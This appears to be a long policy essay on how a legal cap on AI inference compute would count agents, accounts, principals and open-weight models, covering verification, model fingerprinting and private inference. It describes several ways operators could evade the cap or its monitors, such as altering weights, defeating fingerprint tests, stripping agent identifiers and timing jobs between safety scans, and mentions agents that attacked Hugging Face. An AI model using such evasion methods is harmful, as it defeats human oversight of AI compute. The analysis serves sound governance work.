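Suppose the engineering firm runs a third of its agents in each of three countries, and each country applies the cap of 10^20 FLOP/s to computing on its own territory. Each third uses 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, so the project is legal everywhere. Each government can inspect its own data centres and demand its own providers' records, but it cannot compel the other two governments to hand over theirs.

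Countries would therefore need to agree on whether to count compute where the chips are, where the provider is based or where the principal is based. The first option lets inspectors visit the chips, but it gives the firm three allowances. The second would give one government the figures for a provider's servers worldwide, but no government would have all the figures for a firm that uses providers from three countries. The third matches the purpose of the cap best, but the principal's government would depend on foreign providers for its figures.

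A treaty could require each government to collect reports on the chips in its territory and pass on the totals for any principal above the reporting threshold. A joint register would add up each principal's totals and compare the sum with a single worldwide cap. A principal with subsidiaries in several countries would count once, under the control test. The register would miss chips in countries outside the treaty. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* lists companies' ability to move to the laxest jurisdiction as one of four reasons for states to cooperate, and finds strong benefits in international rules for compute providers.

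Providers already have some of the necessary records. Ansari notes that Anthropic lets customers restrict processing to the United States or allow it anywhere, and applies one rate limit to both, so it already adds up a customer's use across borders. But providers' location records generally show where they accepted and routed a request, not which chips processed it. Some services also spread requests over several regions automatically, so an ordinary customer could use chips in two countries without choosing to.

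*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, concludes that with serious effort, governments could verify compliance with rules on developing and deploying AI in data centres within a few years. One scheme would install special verification hardware in data centres and build another data centre, trusted by all sides, to run calculations on confidential data. That centre could add up a principal's compute without showing any government the separate figures.

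Verification between rival countries also calls for more suspicion than domestic regulation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises inspectors to assume that a cloud company's many customers may all be working for one actor. Under an inference cap, that assumption means counting the company's whole fleet as one system. This might be a sensible way to choose which data centres to inspect, but it would be unfair to use it to decide who has broken the cap.

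### When a state runs the servers

All these duties depend on someone keeping honest records. Ansari tested his twenty mechanisms against twelve kinds of adversary, combining three levels of capability with four roles: the developer, the company that serves the model, the user, and someone who retrains or builds on the model. None was adequate against a highly capable state that serves the model itself. The table gives his ratings for the mechanisms closest to an inference cap.

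| Mechanism | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting tokens for each request | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Identifying accounts and tracing requests | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Recording which region served a request | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Rate limits | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| A hardware-backed certificate for each output | 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The last row is close to the certificates in Aguirre's plan. Ansari thinks these need perhaps five to ten years of research, and he rates them fully adequate against none of the twelve adversaries. The ratings are his own judgements. A second person independently rated the readiness of seven mechanisms and agreed exactly on five, but didn't check the ratings against adversaries.

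The operator of the servers produces the token counts and sets the rate limits. A state that ran its own project could therefore report twelve million agents as twelve million chats. Other countries would have to rely on counting the state's chips and metering the electricity those chips use, which gives only an upper limit on any one project's speed.

### What a shared register would reveal

Businesses could object that a register of their compute would expose what they are doing, since even totals can be revealing. Competitors might infer from a sudden rise in one company's use that a product is near release, and a government could learn whose services a person prefers from a record of every vendor they use. Seferis and Fist suggest replacing names with customer identifiers, but the same identifier has to work at every provider, so whoever holds the key can still link a customer's records.

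At the proposed thresholds, this is a serious concern for only a few large companies. Even an always-on agent running at top speed would use less than a ten-thousandth of the 10^18 FLOP/s that triggers a report, so private users wouldn't appear in the register. Google said some companies were each processing a trillion tokens a day. That would take about 2.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s on the 100-billion-parameter model, so those companies would appear. They could probably tolerate this if the register held only totals and was covered by secrecy duties.

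The objection is stronger at the next stage, when an investigator has to decide whether several accounts belong together. To attribute its cases, Anthropic matched request data to individual employees. Its investigations also turned up requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek had allegedly forwarded from their own customers, including login details for a Russian government database and the plans of a Chinese company's main AI programme. Those customers probably did not know that Anthropic had their data.

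*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists among the field's unsolved problems how to classify customers' workloads without invading their privacy and how to prevent customers from evading classification by splitting a workload. Solving one tends to make the other harder, because customers can hide the connection between the parts more easily when investigators are allowed to see less.

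A law could limit the damage to privacy by requiring evidence before anyone reads customers' text. The register would use only totals, and the presumptions about common payers, ownership and shared stores would rely on records that reveal little about the work itself. A regulator would need a court order to go further. Some projects would escape, particularly those that used stolen identities or kept every account small. That seems acceptable at a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, because a project that large would be hard to hide from every provider at once. If a regulator cut the cap a hundredfold, to 10^18 FLOP/s, evaders would need only a hundredth as many accounts, and the exemption for small accounts would have to shrink to keep the same protection. The regulator would then have to check anyone who used more than a tenth of an ordinary session, which would include nearly everyone who chats with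 a model.

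## Open-weight models run by many operators

Identity checks and shared registers depend on providers that keep records. A company that publishes a model's weights can't control or record who runs the model, because anyone with enough hardware can download the files and run it without telling anybody. This causes the most trouble for the simplest counting rule, which adds up all the compute used to run one set of weights.

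### One allowance for strangers, or several for one company

The five hundred firms in the earlier example run the same published weights on their own chips, each at 2.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Under a weights rule, they share one cap of 10^20 FLOP/s. The first 416 firms to start stay within it, and the 417th takes the total over. But neither that firm nor the developer can know this, because running published weights doesn't notify anyone.

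The rule can also count one system as two. Suppose one company wants to run 15 million agents on a published model, which takes 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s. If the law identifies a model by its exact weights, the company could slightly change one weight in half of its copies. It would then have two models, each using 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and the agents would work together as before.

A law could prevent this by treating slightly altered weights as the same model, as the European Commission's compute test for modified models usually does. But everyone's fine-tuned copies would then count against the shared allowance, so the five hundred firms would share it with even more unrelated operators.

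### Who runs open-weight models

On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured its lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. Claude Fable 5.1 had done so 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Laboratories may have reached these scores sooner with models they kept private.

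Other estimates of the gap are somewhat larger. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In cyber capabilities the lag was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models?* suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show, though it notes that some hosting companies may serve faulty versions of open models, which would exaggerate the gap. By any of these estimates, a private operator can probably get a closed model's capabilities within about a year.

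Several companies usually serve each popular model. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, lists at least nine hosts for Kimi K3, including Moonshot itself. TokenMonopoly's price-comparison page, *Best value Kimi K2.6 API providers*, lists 22 hosts for that earlier version. Eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on the gateway OpenRouter in August had open weights, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), though OpenRouter's data cover only the traffic it routes.

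Nobody can work out total use from these lists because they leave out private operators. Download counts wouldn't help, since a firm that downloads a model once can run it on ten chips or ten thousand.

### Five ways to be the same model

Researchers have developed tests for whether models share an origin, mostly to settle disputes about copying. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) uses a typical definition, under which a model is derived from another if someone made it by processing the other's weights, for example by further training, instead of training it independently. This definition is clear for copies and fine-tunes, but less clear for models with several parents or with none of the original weights.

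Exact copies of a model are the easiest to identify. A program can compute a file hash, a short code that depends on every bit of the file, and two identical files have the same hash. But changing one weight, or saving the same weights in a different file format, changes the hash completely.

A reduced-precision copy stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory. Its hash differs from the original's, but most of its weights are nearly the same. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) compares weights at the same positions in two models. One of its measures, cosine similarity, is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A four-bit copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. The program needed only 149 MB of the copy's 4.4 GB file.

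Fine-tuning also leaves most weights close to their original values. Bin Adil and Aamir tested 13 models whose publishers had documented their parents, and the program found the right parent every time. It made no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. They caution that this small test doesn't rule out errors. The program also mistook one lightly fine-tuned model for a reduced-precision copy, because the training had hardly changed its weights.

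A merge combines the weights of two or more models, usually fine-tunes of the same base. The parents are therefore nearly identical, and comparing them directly reveals little about the mixture. Bin Adil and Aamir get around this by subtracting the base and comparing only the changes. For parents A and B,

merge − base ≈ a × (A − base) + b × (B − base),

and the program finds the values of a and b that fit best. For Monarch-7B, a merge of three models, the published shares were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the program recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. However, it declined to certify that the model was a merge, because two of the parents were too alike and the merging method had added noise. It also needs a list of possible parents to try.

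A merged model has no obvious place under a weights rule. Suppose two companies each fine-tune a model so heavily that the law treats the results as new models, and a third company merges them in equal parts. The merged model has an equal claim to either company's allowance. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier tests name only one parent, and proposes a statistical method that returns all of a model's likely relatives. The method is useful for tracing the merged model's history, but a regulator would still have to decide which allowance it uses.

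According to Bin Adil and Aamir, a distilled model learns from its teacher's outputs and shares none of its weights, so comparing weights cannot reveal the link between them. If the law still counted the two as one model, Anthropic might have to share an inference compute allowance with the Chinese laboratories it accuses of training on Claude's replies.

### Recognising a model by its answers

Some tests only require asking a model questions, so they can be used when a company won't show its weights. From 3,000 multiple-choice questions, *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) selects 40 on which the original model consistently makes the same mistake, even when the options are reordered, and an unrelated model rarely makes it. It then puts these questions to the suspect model. In one comparison, a descendant matched the original's answer on 39 of the 40 questions, and an unrelated model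 matched it on 10.

Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 770 pairs of models. When set to flag 1% of unrelated pairs by mistake, it recognised 87.8% of related pairs, compared with 19.4% for the best of four older methods. The older methods did much better when every model received the questions as plain text without chat formatting. The best of them then recognised 81.6%, compared with 89.8% for Stemma. The related pairs included distilled models, but the overall figures don't show how well Stemma recognises those in particular.

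A 1% error rate is too high for searching the internet. Hugging Face hosted about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to Bin Adil and Aamir, and more than 60% of its models have no stated parent. If a regulator could test every repository against one original model at that error rate, it might wrongly flag up to 29,000 of them. Many repositories don't contain language models, so the real number would be lower, but it would still be far too high for automatic penalties. Zhang and colleagues warn against using the method as the sole basis for enforcement.

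Developers can also plant a signature before they publish a model. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) trains a model to follow private patterns when it writes about certain subjects, and these patterns remain detectable even after fine-tuning or distillation. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) reports perfect detection after four kinds of merge in which the marked model contributed 40%, while several older methods failed badly. These signatures require the developer's cooperation and cannot be added to weights that people have already downloaded.

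| Relation to the original | File hash | Weight comparison | Questions to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Matches | Matches | Usually matches |
| Reduced-precision copy | Differs | Usually matches | Usually matches |
| Fine-tune | Differs | Usually matches | Usually matches |
| Merge | Differs | Can match if the parents are known | Often matches |
| Distilled model | Differs | No link | Sometimes matches |

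The table assumes that nobody is trying to hide a model's origin, but an inference cap would give operators a reason to. An operator can reorder a model's internal units and rearrange the connections to match. The model then behaves the same, but a direct comparison of weights shows little in common. Bin Adil and Aamir also compare properties that reordering doesn't change, but they don't claim to catch someone willing to retrain a model extensively. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare how a model's internal numbers change from layer to layer, and report that this method still works after reordering and some deliberate attacks. However, it requires access to the model's internals. An operator could also defeat Stemma by recognising its public exam questions and answering them differently, which is why Zhang and colleagues suggest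 using private ones.

Even an honest dispute over whether one model was derived from another can be hard to settle. In July 2025 an anonymous group found a correlation of 0.927 between certain weight statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's, and according to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party was able to repeat the analysis.

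Better tests wouldn't fix the weights rule, because the five hundred firms would still share an allowance without working together. But the tests could help a regulator who converts tokens to FLOP, since the conversion depends on which model produced the tokens. A host could understate its compute by claiming to run a smaller model. Stemma takes about 38 seconds to check a model once the questions are ready, so an inspector could easily test a host's claim by sending it the questions as an ordinary customer.

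### The operator, the host and the chip owner

A regulator could instead count systems by who runs the model. Suppose a drug company runs agents on Kimi K3 through a hosting company, which rents chips from a cloud company. The drug company is the operator because it decides what the agents work on. The other two are the host and the chip owner.

Counting by operator fits the purpose of a cap best. It counts the five hundred firms separately and adds together one company's altered copies, whatever the company calls them. But it is the same as counting by principal, so it has the same weaknesses with large organisations. If the drug company runs the model on its own chips, it also writes its own report, and no outside company has records to check that report against.

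The host has those records, but only for its own customers. OpenRouter's *MoonshotAI* page explains that several companies host the same model and that the gateway chooses one for each request according to price and speed. The drug company's agents could therefore be spread over nine hosts without anyone meaning to evade the law. OpenRouter could add up their usage more easily than any host could, so a reporting duty should cover gateways too. Neither hosts nor gateways would know about a model that someone runs privately.

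Chip owners know how much hardware they have even when a model runs privately, so counting chips can still show that a small firm has too little hardware to exceed the cap. But an owner who rents out chips may not know which model is running or for whom, and an inspector must first find the chips.

Running an open-weight model privately takes fairly little hardware. OpenRouter lists Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits each, one copy would fill about 18 H100s, slightly more than the 16 that MIRI's draft treaty would allow outside a monitored facility. Smaller models need much less. In August, Willison noted that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion parameters, scored within a point of models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion on Artificial Analysis's index. Mozilla is less optimistic about small machines. It estimates a loss of ten points compared with the best models when running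 on one server, and 23 points on a single graphics chip.

### Volunteers' machines

Volunteers could also run a model together on computers at home. In November 2025 Willison reported that a developer had run Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on two desktop Macs at 15 tokens a second. The software used pipeline parallelism, in which one machine computes some of the model's layers and passes the results to the next machine, which computes the rest.

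Running a model split across machines is much slower over the internet. Suppose ten volunteers each hold a tenth of a model, and each handover takes a tenth of a second. Each token then takes at least a second, so a 500-token summary takes more than eight minutes. The machines could work on other sessions while they wait, so the network could still run many slow agents at once. If each agent used 2 × 10^11 FLOP/s, 500 million of them would reach Aguirre's cap.

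Volunteers whose machines have enough memory could instead run whole copies of the model and exchange only finished text, which needs very little bandwidth. Kimi K2 Thinking uses about 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, so the two Macs did about 10^12 FLOP/s, and it would take about 100 million such pairs to reach the cap. Even if each pair could do ten times as much by handling several sessions together, it would still take about ten million pairs.

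None of these volunteers would have enough chips for a regulator to notice, and there would be no hosting company to keep accounts. If one organiser handed out the tasks, counting by operator would still work in principle, and the organiser would be responsible for the total. If a public program handed out the tasks with nobody in charge, the law could treat the volunteers as acting in concert, but it would be hard to say who should slow down. Under a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, such a project is unlikely because it would have to be so large. Under a cap of 10^18, about a million pairs would be enough without any batching, which is still a lot of people but more plausible.

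### Whether open weights defeat a cap

Ansari cites several arguments that published weights undermine controls at cloud companies. Alexander argues that highly capable open-weight models have made such controls partly obsolete, because people can run the models in so many places. Gomes argues that restricting access to the models without also governing the hardware only moves the risk elsewhere. Open weights also make emergency shutdowns much harder, since a developer can switch off its own service but not the copies that other people have downloaded.

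These arguments are convincing against any cap that relies on the developer or on the identity of the weights. They are weaker against a cap on a coordinated project, because publishing the weights doesn't give anyone the chips to run them. A project at 10^20 FLOP/s needs about 200,000 H100s running at half their rated speed. To stay within MIRI's limit of 16 chips per site, its owner would need 12,500 separate sites. Someone would have to buy or rent the chips, and only a few companies make the most advanced ones.

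Ord gives a further reason to focus on hardware. If models improve mainly by using more compute on each task, it matters less who has the weights and more who can afford to run them. But he points out that someone who needs high performance on only a few tasks, such as learning how to make a biological weapon, might then get it from a wider range of models. A speed limit at the proposed level wouldn't stop that person, whether the weights were open or closed.

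In their reply, the defenders assume that a dangerous project needs a great deal of compute, which becomes less certain as small models improve. If Qwen 3.8 uses all of its 27 billion parameters for each token, twelve million agents writing 50 tokens a second would use about 3.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, less than a third of the cap. The project would still need about 65,000 H100s at half speed, which would be hard to hide from a government that tracked chip sales. But if a regulator lowered the cap as small models improved, it would have to look for much smaller clusters. A cap of 10^18 FLOP/s corresponds to about 2,000 H100s at half speed, and a company could split those among 125 sites of 16 chips each.

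## What each counting rule would do to commercial services

Most companies that run AI models aren't trying to hide anything, but a cap could burden them even if they never came near it. Four rules cover most of the choices: count a provider's whole fleet as one system, count each customer account, count each agent tree, or count each principal, with an exemption for sessions that the operator proves are isolated. Nobody seems to have worked out how these rules would affect businesses, so the cases below are illustrations that reuse the earlier traffic estimates.

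The chatbot has twelve million simultaneous sessions. The API seller handles as much traffic as Google did in October, and its largest customer uses a trillion tokens a day. The cloud host runs models for the five hundred firms from the earlier example, which in this case rent their chips. The office company has 24,000 employees with one agent each, and the laboratory has 30,000 research agents arranged in trees of ten. The table gives the largest unit under each rule as a share of Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s.

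| Business | Whole fleet | Account | Agent tree | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbot | 120% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| API seller | 107% | 2.3% | at most 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Cloud host | 120% | 0.24% | under 0.001% | 0.24% |
| Office company | part of its vendor's total | 0.24% | under 0.001% | 0.24% |
| Laboratory | 0.3%, if the law covers it | no account | under 0.001% | 0.3% |

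At the proposed level, only the fleet rule would force anyone to compute less. The other three would require companies to keep records, check identities and drop some product features. If a regulator cut the cap to 10^18 FLOP/s, the API seller's largest customer would also exceed it under an account or principal rule.

### Counting the whole fleet

The chatbot's users ask for 600 million tokens a second, but the cap allows only 500 million on the 100-billion model, so the provider would have to cut its compute by a sixth. Slowing every reply wouldn't achieve that, because more replies would be in progress at any moment and the total would stay the same until some people gave up. The provider would have to refuse requests, move them to quieter hours, write shorter answers or send some users to a smaller model. Sending a third of the traffic to a model with half as many active parameters would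 bring the total down to exactly the cap. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI already sells a model, GPT-6.1 Sol, that comes close to its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, at a fifth of the price, though price is only a rough guide to compute.

Prices would probably rise, because a provider could not raise its legal limit by buying more chips. It would have a reason to sell its 500 million tokens a second to whoever paid most, so a schoolchild on a free plan might lose out to a research firm running a thousand agents, which is nearly the opposite of what the cap is for.

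Two providers with six million sessions each could legally serve the same people on the same chips. The fleet rule therefore acts as a limit on market share. Splitting the service wouldn't waste much computing, since either provider could fill its batches, and some people would welcome the extra competition. But the number of providers would have to keep growing. If Google's API traffic quadrupled again, it would take five companies to carry it. The engineering firm could also divide its 15 million agents among several providers, so the rule would do little to stop the project that worries supporters of a cap.

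A large developer might also get more than one allowance without breaking up. Anthropic plans to support its latest business safeguards on platforms run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as its own, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026). If each cloud company's chips count as that company's fleet, Anthropic's traffic would be split among several caps. However, each cloud company would have to fit Anthropic's models and other developers' models under a single cap. The cloud host in the table could keep 416 of its 500 customers, and the rest would have to find another host or buy chips.

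The fleet rule has its worst effect on the laboratory if it counts only computing for customers. A company at its limit could then use new chips only for its own research, so it would turn away customers and start more research agents, which are much closer to the kind of project that AI 2027 describes. Counting internal research too would fix this, and it would displace few customers because the 30,000 agents use only 0.3% of the cap.

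### Counting each account

A rule that counts each account as one system would hardly affect a consumer chatbot, which already limits what each user can do. A service that lets people chat without signing in would need a default limit, such as a small allowance for each connection. An API seller would only have to adapt the token limits it already applies.

This rule would favour providers that sell directly to the public over companies that build on their models. Suppose a start-up runs a chat app through one account with the API seller and has twelve million users at once. It would exceed the cap by 20%. The seller's own chatbot could have just as many users and stay legal, because each user has a separate account with the seller.

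The start-up could pass on an identifier for each user, as Fahey suggested for OpenRouter. But its supplier, which may also be its competitor, would then learn how many customers the start-up has and how much each one uses. 凤凰网 reports another arrangement, in which OpenAI now lets people sign in to 16 partners' products with ChatGPT and use their own plan's allowance there. Their compute would then count against their own accounts, but the partners would depend on OpenAI even more than they do now.

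The laboratory has no customer account that the rule could count, but a law could require it to meter its research agents as though they were a customer. This would add little work for a company that already tracks compute by project.

### Counting each agent tree

An agent-tree rule would leave every business in the table far below the cap, but it would require the most new record-keeping. Every request would have to carry identifiers that link a subagent to its parent, so API sellers, hosts and makers of agent software would have to adopt a common format. OpenAI has published the code of the agent framework behind dots and Codex, its coding agent, as 凤凰网 also reports. Having the code public would make it easier to add identifiers to widely used software, but also easier for a customer to remove them.

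The rule would also affect how companies build agents. A tree begins with an agent that a person or an ordinary program started, so a firm could replace its lead agent with a simple script that launches a thousand agents and collects their files. Each agent would then be a separate tree. The firm would lose the lead agent's ability to change the plan as results came in, but that might matter very little for routine office work. Software vendors would have a reason to sell this design even when it worked less well.

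### Private inference

A provider can check these identifiers only if it can tell how its customers' agents are connected, and AI companies are now building services that keep them from seeing their customers' work. In September 2026 OpenAI presented Private Intelligence, a package for businesses that covers both safety checks and running the model.

The package's safety checks build on zero data retention, under which OpenAI keeps none of an eligible customer's prompts or replies. Automated systems used to check each interaction separately. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that some dangers show up only across several interactions, for example when people coordinate across accounts. Under the new system, called Private Safety Processing, the text stays in storage the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer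 holds. Software looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. Even after an alert, OpenAI's staff can't read the text unless the customer shares it.

Private inference also hides the text while the model is processing it. OpenAI was testing this with a few customers in November, according to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Such systems generally use confidential computing, in which the hardware isolates a program and encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The hardware can also sign a statement identifying the program it is running, which the customer can check before sending anything.

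A provider could count a tree's compute from token counts and identifiers while everything else stayed encrypted. But encryption would make it harder to catch a customer who supplied false identifiers. The provider couldn't run one of the checks described earlier, which compares a session's first prompt with what another session has just written. Nor could outside investigators go through transcripts, as METR did after the attack on Hugging Face, unless the customer agreed.

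A provider could put the counting program inside the protected hardware. The program would compare the texts, rebuild the tree, add up its compute and release only the total, much as Private Safety Processing releases only a category and a severity. This design is hypothetical, and OpenAI hasn't offered it. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and protected hardware can support strong safety checks without routine human access, but acknowledges difficulties with appeals, incidents and software updates. Appeals would be especially difficult under a cap, because if a company's agents stopped after the program wrongly joined two trees, the provider couldn't look at the evidence to correct the mistake.

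Anthropic's version has other gaps. Its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it opened as a public test in November, keep 30 days of prompts and replies in the customer's own cloud storage. Metz reports that Anthropic's software runs occasional 15-minute scans of this data. The earlier 100-subagent job took 220 seconds, so it could start and finish between two scans. The system also doesn't automatically cover uploaded files, batch job results or sessions of Anthropic's managed agents, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026). Agents could easily use files and batch results to leave work for one another.

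OpenAI's scheme covers eligible business and API customers but not consumer plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. The difficulty is therefore mainly with companies, which are also the customers most likely to run large groups of agents.

Anthropic's experience suggests that businesses care a great deal about whether a provider keeps their data. In June it announced that it would keep 30 days of data from users of its most capable models, conceding that this would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". Customers objected, and by November Anthropic had built a way for them to hold the data themselves. It expects the storage to cost them very little, so they probably objected more to who held the data than to the expense. A legal duty that bound all providers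 would at least remove their fear of losing customers to a rival with laxer rules.

### Counting principals, with an exemption for isolation

Under a principal rule, providers would need to know who is behind each large account. At the proposed cap they could skip the checks for small accounts, so ordinary chatbot users would notice nothing. API sellers and cloud hosts would have to verify their business customers and report those above 10^18 FLOP/s. Much of the cost of building a system for this doesn't depend on the number of customers, so the rule would probably favour large providers, whereas the fleet rule favours small ones.

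The office company uses 0.24% of the cap, so it would have no reason to claim an exemption. But if each employee's agent had nine helpers and a regulator had cut the cap to 10^18 FLOP/s, the company would be at 2.4 times the cap unless it could prove that its employees' agents worked separately.

The exemption would then favor products without shared memory, while vendors are moving in the other direction. OpenAI's September launches included shared tasks for teams and specialist dots, which a company sets up centrally for jobs such as accounting or legal work (凤凰网). A firm that wanted the exemption might have to turn off features like these or buy from a vendor that doesn't offer them. Memory that belongs to one employee would be less of a problem, because the exemption could still treat each employee's agents as one group.

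A counting rule that leads a firm to remove shared memory can also increase the compute it uses. Suppose ten agents need the main points of a 20,000-token report. If one agent reads it and puts a 500-token summary on a shared page for the other nine, they process 25,000 tokens in total. If each agent has to read the report itself, they process 200,000, eight times as many, before any savings from caching.

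The exemption would do less damage if it followed the earlier distinction between a handbook that everyone consults and a notebook that agents keep rewriting. Some features would still suffer, because a shared notebook is what makes a team of agents useful.

The laboratory probably couldn't claim the exemption, since its agents are likely to share code and results. It wouldn't need to, because it would use only 0.3% of the cap, but it would have to keep its own records, and no outside provider could confirm them.

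### What happened when employers capped their staff

Several companies limited their employees' use of AI in 2026. These limits are about money, but they give some idea of how people respond to individual allowances. According to Gurman's *Apple lowers internal AI usage budgets in move to reduce spending*, Apple cut some engineers' daily allowance from $300 to $200 in October and was considering $100. Many of its other teams had $100 a day, which might fall to $25 for some. Tesla set a limit of $200 a week, and Uber allowed $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool.

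Some Apple employees told Gurman that few people had been using the full $300, so the savings were unclear. An inference cap far above normal use would similarly change little at first. People who reach a limit can often get it raised. Apple's senior managers can grant exemptions. Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping* describes how the advertising agency PMG limits staff to $50 a day, but gives people who keep reaching the limit either a larger budget or advice on other models. A regulator should expect many requests for exemptions and decide in advance who may grant them.

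Companies also turn to other models. Apple is directing some teams to cheaper models or ones that run on their own devices, and Meta has encouraged staff to use its internal tools. The bank Revolut has moved from Claude to open-weight models on its own infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *Apple set to slash employee AI token spending*, which doesn't attribute the move to a cap. Under an inference cap, switching to a smaller model would reduce compute, but switching to private hardware would mainly remove the work from a provider's records.

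Accenture cut its central allowance for Claude to $29 per employee a month and charged anything above that to individual projects or teams, according to Infobae's *Apple recorta el gasto en IA de sus ingenieros* (2026). Digiday reports that the agency Dept caps teams instead of individuals. Employers apparently find that the team or project is often a more sensible unit to count than the person, which fits the earlier argument that what matters is who is working together.

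This is modest evidence. The reports rely largely on managers' impressions and a few unnamed employees, and nobody seems to have measured how the caps changed anyone's work. The caps also limit daily spending rather than speed, so an employee who reaches one must stop, while a firm under an inference cap can finish the same work by taking longer. And a company that sets its own cap can drop it whenever it gets in the way.

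### Whether a cap should spare large services

A counting rule should spare services that answer questions from independent users, but not everything a company does for profit. As noted earlier, more users don't make a chatbot more capable, and a law that closed popular services would quickly lose public support. These seem like good reasons to leave such services alone, but they don't justify exempting all commerce. The car maker's battery project, for example, is commercial, but it is also a coordinated group of twelve million agents.

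One could argue that a cap should burden large services. Ord's argument about total human-equivalent work gives this view some support, since a hundred projects just under the cap can change the world more than one project just over it. Big fleets also pose a more direct risk. A provider could take the chips that serve twelve million chats and, within minutes, use them to run twelve million agents on a plan of its own. A principal rule prohibits this, but enforcing it depends on the provider's own records. A fleet cap that covers internal use limits the provider's total whatever the provider claims to be doing.

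That is the best argument for a fleet rule, and it is strongest where records are least trustworthy, as with a state that runs its own servers. For ordinary companies, the drawbacks seem too great. A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s on everything a company runs would stop Google from serving its present customers, but would still permit a ten-million-agent project at any company willing to give up its other business. Inspectors could instead watch for sudden shifts of chips from serving customers to internal work, which they could see in a provider's totals without reading any conversations.

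Others would drop the counting and limit what models can do or how they behave. In the work that Ansari reviews, Hooker calls thresholds on training compute shortsighted, because the link between compute and risk isn't stable and more compute doesn't always mean more risk. Watson wants regulators to weigh several sources of capability together. Pistillo and colleagues would keep thresholds as a practical device but add capability tests and monitoring after release. All three discuss training, but their doubts apply to inference too. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used about 0.01% of Aguirre's limit, so a cap at that level wouldn't have stopped them, but a system that looked for signs of hacking might have.

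A limit on capability would also be simpler for most businesses, because a provider would test a model once instead of metering every customer. But tests of a single model may miss what a large group of agents can do together, which an inference cap is meant to address. Limits on behaviour would cover groups, but a person or program would have to examine what customers and their agents do. Anthropic wanted those 30 days of data to look for attacks, not to count FLOP, and its customers objected. A principal rule at the proposed cap would need detailed evidence from only the few customers near the limit, while monitoring for dangerous behaviour has to cover small customers too.
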